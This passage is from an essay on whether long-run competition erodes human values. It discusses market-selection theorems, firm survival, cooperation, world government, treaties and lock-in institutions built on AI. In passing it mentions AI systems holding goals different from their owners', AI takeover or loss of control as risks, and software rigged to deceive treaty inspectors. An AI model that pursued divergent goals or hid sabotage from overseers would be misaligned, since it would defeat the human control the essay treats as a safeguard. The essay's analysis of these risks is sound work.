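In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised the concern that people may not use their resources for the long run at all. Suppose people control 90% of resources but devote only 5% of these to the distant future, while AI systems control the other 10% and devote all of it. The AI systems would then provide about 69% of the resources devoted to the distant future. Christiano had called this a one-time advantage, since it does not grow each year like the advantage in the opening example. Wei Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he was also worried about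 people not understanding or caring about the long term, and that some might hand their resources to an AI system with different goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

The locusts in Carlsmith's talk are a more extreme exception, because they have nothing to save up for. But Carlsmith concedes that it is slightly unfair to search through every possible set of values for one that would beat ours. Some such set almost certainly exists, but it matters only if competition would produce actors who hold it. He also thinks there is steady pressure toward such values, because anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage.

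### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a more precise version of this problem by asking whether markets eventually take wealth away from certain kinds of investor. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in some economies with complete markets, where people can trade contracts on every possible future event, an investor's survival depends entirely on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. The result can fail when markets are incomplete.

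A simpler model in *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), which builds on this work and on earlier results by Alvaro Sandroni (2000), shows how this happens. A fixed number of investors live forever and trade a single good. Events are independent of each other, like coin tosses, and investors never change their beliefs about how likely each one is. Each investor has a survival index:

ln β − Σ p × ln(p/q)

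β is the investor's discount factor, which is how much they value consumption next year compared with the same consumption this year. For each possible event, p is its true probability and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market almost certainly vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero.

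Suppose a coin is fair, and Ann knows this while Ben believes it has a 60% chance of landing heads. The sum is 0 for Ann and about 0.02 for Ben. If they are equally patient, Ben loses about 2% a year relative to Ann, because he keeps paying too much for contracts that pay out on heads. But if Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.041, so Ben survives and Ann vanishes because his greater patience outweighs his less accurate belief.

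The result about patience generalizes the arithmetic at the start of this section. Logarithmic utility is a standard way to model how extra consumption matters less to people who already consume a lot. An investor with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95 consumes 5% of their wealth each year, while one with a discount factor of 0.96 consumes 4%. If they start with equal wealth and have the same beliefs, after 500 years the first has about 0.5% as much wealth as the second.

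The most encouraging result for the postponement argument is that patience is the only one of people's tastes that affects their survival. Selfish and altruistic investors with the same patience and beliefs do equally well, which supports Tomasik's doubt that selection for patience would favour altruists in particular. However, Blume and Easley's model also implies that an investor who is even slightly more patient wins eventually. With an advantage of 0.01% a year, the ratio of two investors' wealth takes about 23,000 years to change tenfold.

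The theorem applies to values only with several qualifications. Tastes in the model concern how much investors gain from consuming more of a single good, so the model does not distinguish between spending on a yacht and spending on a hospital. Nobody in the model can steal, conquer a neighbour or make copies of themselves. Total resources must stay within fixed limits or grow slowly enough. Finally, real markets are far from complete, especially over long periods. Nobody today can buy a contract that pays out if a war starts in the year 2300. Blume and Easley showed that tastes can affect survival in incomplete markets, so the theorem is least reassuring about the distant future.

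### Why profit-maximising firms can fail

Many economists have assumed that firms must maximise profit because those that don't will go bankrupt. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model in which nearly the opposite happens. In the model, a firm's earnings vary randomly. Its owner decides how much to keep in reserve and how much to pay out, and the firm fails if its reserves run out. Maximising profit means maximising the expected value of all payouts, with later ones counting for less.

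Dutta and Radner proved that a firm whose owner maximises profit is certain to fail eventually. Each addition to the firm's reserves is worth less than the one before, so beyond a certain level the owner does better to pay the money out. Because the reserves never rise above that level, a long enough run of losses will at some point exhaust them. A firm with a 5% chance of failing each decade would have about an 8% chance of lasting 500 years and a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000.

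A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average can survive forever, because its reserves tend to grow. In the simplest case, where the average and variance of its earnings are constant, the chance that it ever fails is

e^(−2dy/v)

Here y is its starting reserve, d is the average amount it adds to the reserve each year, and v is the variance of its yearly earnings. If it starts with 50, adds 2 a year on average, and its yearly earnings have a variance of 100, there is about an 86% chance that it never fails.

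Such firms also need investors. Dutta and Radner showed that some will find them if potential firms are varied enough and the market does not demand the highest return that any firm could offer. After a long time, almost all surviving firms will be ones that do not maximise profit, even if new firms keep arriving. The result also depends on returns diminishing as a firm grows, and on firms being unable to raise more money once their reserves are gone.

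Dutta and Radner's result gives good reason to doubt that competition leaves only those who single-mindedly pursue what it is supposed to reward, but much less reason to expect good values to survive. Firms survive in the model by keeping money in reserve, so a firm that gave all its spare money to the poor would fail for the same reason as one that gave it to shareholders. Survival also doesn't require a large market share, so the survivors could end up like Bostrom's hobbyists.

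A firm can also outlast its rivals by giving up profit to hurt them. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer considers firms large enough to affect each other's profits. Suppose two firms each earn 10, and one starts a price war that cuts its own profit to 8 and its rival's to 5. The first firm is now more likely to fail than before, but it may outlast the rival that kept maximising profit. Competition here rewards spite, and people with good values may be unwilling to act that way.

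### When competition rewards cooperation

Competition also rewards some things that people value. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that human values are not arbitrary, because evolution produced them under fierce competition. He points out that rivals can band together against anyone who is about to take over, which requires some ability to cooperate. If competition created love and loyalty, more of it might not destroy them.

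A simple example shows how honesty can pay. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from every honest deal, and either could cheat to gain 5 once, after which the other would never deal with them again. If there is a chance p that they will have the opportunity to trade again after each deal, an honest trader can expect a total of

3 / (1 − p)

This is more than 5 whenever p is above 40%. An entirely selfish trader would then be honest too. If others heard about the cheating and also refused to trade with the cheater, honesty would be more profitable even when the same two people rarely met.

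The cheated trader in this example can walk away, but many of those whom good people want to protect cannot. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep returning favours because it helps them succeed, but he is much less sure that compassion for animals or other powerless beings will last. Markets have a similar limit. When an audience member suggested to Carlsmith that market competition rewards goodness because companies have to give people what they want, he answered that markets serve people's wishes in proportion to their wealth. If the richest actors want something worthless, companies will compete to provide it.

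Cooperation may also survive while the motives behind it disappear. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* argues that a sufficiently capable AI system could work out when cooperation is useful without caring about anyone, and that this would not be real friendship. The motive also affects behavior, since a trader who is honest only because it is profitable will cheat in a deal they know is the last, while one who values honesty for its own sake won't. The trader who values honesty would have an advantage if others could reliably tell the two apart. Otherwise, the strategic trader could have the same reputation and also profit from cheating in the last deal.

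Other good things might survive because competitors cannot do without them. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any mind that is intelligent enough and can reflect on itself would be conscious. If so, even a world of locusts would contain a lot of consciousness, since locusts need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight each other. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and notes that missiles, for example, are not very beautiful.

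### Which values are at risk

Values are most clearly at risk if people have to act on them continually. For example, someone who wants great art to exist can wait 500 years for it, but someone who wants today's children to have happy childhoods can't wait. Carlsmith mentions that good actors may have to protect frail biological humans, while rivals who don't care about humans can skip this work.

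Such a commitment is more dangerous if its cost grows with wealth, as in the opening example. Suppose instead that the cost stays fixed at 1% of the group's initial wealth each year, as it might if the group were caring for a population of constant size. If wealth earns 3% a year, paying this cost forever is like giving up a third of the initial wealth at the start (1% divided by 3%). The group's wealth then never falls below about two-thirds of its rival's. Basic care for a stable population could therefore survive competition that would eliminate a promise to share a fixed percentage of all wealth, provided the economy grows and the rival does not use its larger share to attack.

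Values that forbid effective means, such as lying, stealing or exploiting others, are also at risk, because people can't wait until they have won to follow them. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive strategies may involve suffering or tyranny. The success of liberal democracies is some evidence against this, but he points out that it covers only about a century and few of the possible ways to organise a society. As the trading example shows, a rule against cheating may be only a small disadvantage, or even help, when others can detect and punish cheats. Rules that protect those who cannot retaliate are more vulnerable.

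People who can postpone acting on their values still have to keep them while they wait. Suppose a foundation saves for 500 years under twenty generations of trustees, and each generation has a 95% chance of keeping to the foundation's original purpose. The chance that the purpose survives all twenty is about 36%. If each generation has a 99% chance, this rises to 82%. Assadi thinks AI systems could do much better, because they need not age or die, can use error correction to preserve complicated information, and might be reset to an earlier state if their goals changed.

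Accurate copying does not fully solve the problem, because people may want their values to improve as they learn. A group that allows this needs a way to distinguish improvements from changes caused by competition, which Assadi thinks could reshape what digital minds want. Carlsmith adds that actors who don't care whether their values change can keep the resources that others use to preserve theirs. The longer a group has to wait, the more likely it is that those who finally control its wealth will value saving for its own sake and no longer want what the wealth was saved for.

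## What could end or weaken the competition

A group that puts off acting on its values until it is safe needs the competition to eventually end or become weak enough to ignore. Each of Assadi's three exits would do this: a world government could forbid what competition rewards, rivals could agree to hold back, or a strong defensive advantage would let a community disregard its rivals. Assadi argues that it is hard to see how people could choose without at least one of these exits, though he does not claim that with one they would choose well, or even choose at all.

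### World government

Assadi defines a world government by extending Max Weber's definition of a state: an organisation that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence across the whole world. Such a government could ban a practice that gives an advantage but that people do not want, or remove the advantage. Suppose one group spends nothing on leisure and its wealth grows by 3% a year, while everyone else's grows by 2%. A yearly tax of 1% on the first group's wealth would keep its share from rising. A single country that imposed this tax might fall behind other countries, but a world government would have no rivals.

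In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a broader category, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can control matters such as taxation and territory, and can prevent any threat to its own rule. A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour each other. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies could challenge it. People inside a singleton could still compete, as they do in a liberal state, but under rules that someone had chosen.

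Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from foraging bands to nation states and international bodies. Assadi sees the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

Governments might give up power voluntarily. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot use force. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* describes a debate between writers who favour this softer kind of governance and those who want a full world state. A new ideology could also unite people unexpectedly. In the year 600, someone asking whether one state would rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

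The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That estimate is somewhat high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even a country with 95% of world output might not be able to conquer an enemy with nuclear weapons. But if only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

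### Whether a world state is itself inevitable

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that competition between states will eventually end itself. In his account, people and groups struggle for recognition from others. While states have no common authority, this struggle leads to wars, which military technology makes more and more destructive. Wendt thinks every arrangement short of a world state is therefore unstable, and he describes five stages leading from a loose system of states to a world state. If he is right, the claim that nothing ends the competition is false, because military rivalry itself helps to end it.

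In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objects that Wendt, a leading constructivist in international relations, has abandoned the constructivist view that people can change the structures they live in. On that view, a world state is possible but not inevitable. The objection is not decisive, because people can choose freely and still reach the same outcome from many starting points.

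A more serious problem is that a world state may not be the only stable outcome. Human extinction would also be permanent, and a lasting defensive advantage could keep many independent states safe from each other. If each century there is a 5% chance that a world state forms and a 2% chance that one of these alternatives happens instead, there is about a 71% chance of a world state forming before either alternative happens. A world state might also not last. Assadi points out that even if one lasted a million years, that would be only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth stops supporting life.

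### The danger of permanent tyranny

Bostrom notes that a bad government today has neighbours that may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to follow. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a totalitarian world government could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

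Death has often interrupted tyranny, and new technology might prevent that too. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Dictators usually lose power for other reasons first. This is only limited reassurance, because a world government could also have no foreign enemies. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it, so that a failure in one would not spoil them all.

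### Agreements without a common ruler

Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a higher authority. Assadi takes an example from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their fishing ground into numbered locations, far enough apart that fishing at one did not interfere with fishing at another. Licensed fishers drew lots for a starting location and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Cheating was easy to notice because anyone who took a better location was likely to meet the person whose turn it was.

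The rotation removed the reason to race for the best places. But these fishers worked in one area and could see what the others were doing, and none of them risked conquest by keeping to the rules. Assadi mentions a global example, the successful campaign to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, so limiting them was easier than giving up something with no replacement.

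Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work on war to explain why harder agreements fail. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. War would do each of them damage worth 10, and the first has a 60% chance of winning. The first can expect 50 from fighting, and the second can expect 30. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives the first country between 50 and 70.

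One obstacle to a deal is private information. If the first country has a secret weapon and thinks its chance of winning is 90%, it will demand at least 80. The second still thinks that chance is 60% and will not give up more than 70. The first could reveal its weapon, but the second might then find a defence against it.

The other obstacle is that neither country can guarantee that it will keep to a deal. Suppose the first country accepts 60, and the extra land raises its chance of winning a later war to 80%. The second country could then expect only 10 from fighting, so the first could demand 90. If the second country foresees this, it may prefer to fight now, when it can expect 30. Similarly, rivals who want to slow down a technology may not know how advanced the others are, or trust them not to speed up later. The warning channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed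 on in 2026 may help a little with sharing information, but it does not commit either country to a slower pace.

Several proposed technologies might help with one obstacle or both.

| Proposed aid | Obstacle | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proofs that a claim is true without revealing anything else | Private information | Someone still has to check that the underlying data are genuine |
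| Reliable lie detectors for leaders | Private information | Current techniques are unreliable, and a successor may have other plans |
| Deposits that a country loses if it breaks an agreement | Commitment | Someone has to hold the money, and victory may be worth more |
| Jointly built robots that enforce a treaty | Commitment | One side may hide a flaw in the design |
| AI systems that show each other their code | Both | The workings of neural networks are hard to interpret |

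Deposits would have to be large. If cheating is worth $50 billion and the others have a 50% chance of detecting it, the deposit must exceed $100 billion. A government that thinks its survival is at stake might cheat however large the deposit is.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, showed how someone might sabotage a shared machine. It asked entrants to write rigged warhead-inspection software that would look honest to expert judges. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

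Agreement would be easier if rivals came to want the same things, or if they became so rich that they gained little from taking more. However, Assadi notes that the second possibility depends on present human psychology, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Competition could favour actors who are never satisfied, such as Carlsmith's locusts, and the others would need to be able to stop them by force.

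### Islands and star systems

The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, did not have to compete with farmers before ships could easily reach them. Assadi treats their isolation as a defensive advantage. It required no agreement or military strength, but it lasted only until other people's ships improved. India now bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island, so the islanders who remain isolated depend on the restraint of a much stronger neighbour.

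In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks space might give defenders a more lasting advantage, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Distance may eventually make attack impossible. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that, in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will leave only the nearest few dozen galaxies within reach.

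A defensive advantage could end conquest but intensify the race to claim star systems, because arriving first matters a great deal if owners can hold a system forever. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in our galaxy and to other galaxies. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, the race would favour those who care most about expansion, whereas auctioning the star systems would favour whoever was rich at the time.

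People would also have to consume less now for safety far in the future, and Assadi is unsure that they would. And secure borders would protect tyrants as well as peaceful communities.

### The chance that every exit is missing

Assadi uses the three exits to calculate a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

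Someone who puts each of these chances at 0.7 should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 0.34 or more. If each is 0.2, the bound is 0.008. It is a lower bound because people might have an exit and fail to use it. Assadi wants to show that dismissing the possibility requires a lot of confidence that at least one exit will exist. He does not argue for particular numbers. The bound assumes that humanity does not go extinct or lose control to AI first. A 20% chance that one of these happens would reduce 0.34 to about 0.27.

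The conditional chances are easy to get wrong because the exits may depend on the same things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that engineers learn to build AI systems that rivals can inspect and trust. If they do, each of the three exits independently has a 40% chance of being missing. If they don't, all three are missing. Each exit then has a 70% overall chance of being missing, but the chance that all three are missing is about 53%, not the 34% it would be if the exits were independent.

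The calculation also assumes that competition is certain to decide the outcome if there is no exit. If the chance is only 50%, the result falls from 0.34 to 0.17. Weak selection and patient saving are the main reasons to think the chance might be well below 100%.

### Slow selection and postponed spending

Tomasik calls the present an "age of spandrels", meaning that most of what people do is a by-product of evolution and does not help them survive. Songs and scientific ideas compete for attention, but they adapt to human tastes more than humans adapt to them. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says that a subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are will not last long, whereas Assadi's own opinions about a rebellion in Russia hardly affect his evolutionary fitness.

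If selection stays this weak, competition could continue but have little effect on the future. Values also drift for other reasons, as Tomasik points out, so people could still end up with a world that almost no one wanted.

Assadi gives reasons to expect selection to become stronger. The laws of nature are fixed, so there is probably a best way to do most tasks, and technology must improve more slowly as people approach it. Population could then catch up with economic growth. Groups with many children, such as the Amish, might also become most of humanity, though he is much less sure of this and recommends a paper that disputes it. Slow selection therefore seems unlikely to end the competition by itself, but it gives more time for one of the other ways out to appear.

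Patient groups can postpone spending and keep their share of resources while they compete, but they need to be safe before they can spend those resources. Postponing spending is therefore also not quite a separate way out of the competition, and Assadi discusses it as part of defensive advantage. Slow selection and patient saving are good reasons to put the chance that competition decides the outcome below 100%, but not near zero.

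### Institutions that could last for millions of years

An exit from competition might need to last only until someone makes its results permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve almost any set of values and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years. They contrast this with the view that life will evolve towards maximum reproduction wherever it starts. If they are right, the distant future could depend on what people do early on.

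Computers can already store information very reliably by keeping several copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of recording a digit wrongly, going by the majority reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. An institution could also store its values in an artificial mind and start a fresh copy whenever it needed a judgement on something nobody had foreseen.

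Past regimes failed because of foreign enemies, ageing leaders, new technology and rebellion. AI soldiers and officials that fully shared an institution's goals would not age or join a coup. But Finnveden and colleagues assume the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so their main case requires something like a world government. MacAskill adds that AI systems could enforce a treaty between countries, or that a strong defensive advantage could protect several such institutions.

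Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident about preserving information and preventing outside threats. They are less sure that people could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They argue that lasting institutions are feasible but leave open how likely anyone is to build them.

MacAskill explains how rulers could keep power permanently without having all the necessary technology at the start. They might first secure ten years in power, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. If the chance stays at 10% per period, they will eventually lose power, but they still have a 35% chance of lasting through ten of these doubling periods, which is more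 than 10,000 years.

An early choice could therefore matter for a very long time, even if competition had shaped society until then. Suppose that 10,000 years of competition have eliminated seven of ten ways of organising society. When lasting institutions become possible, two coalitions that favour different remaining options are almost equally strong, and one prevails because of a lucky discovery. Competition has then narrowed the options without determining the winner. If the winning coalition's institutions last a million years, that discovery will have determined how society is organised for about 99% of the whole period.

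MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely its possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century. He thinks events other than extinction or an AI takeover will cause most of this drop. This is a personal estimate, and it depends heavily on general AI arriving within decades and speeding up technological change.

Early choices would matter less if careful moral reflection led people to similar conclusions from most starting points. An institution could prevent this convergence by forbidding any reflection that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues also describe a more flexible kind of institution, which would resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could keep competition from resuming while letting later generations change their minds.
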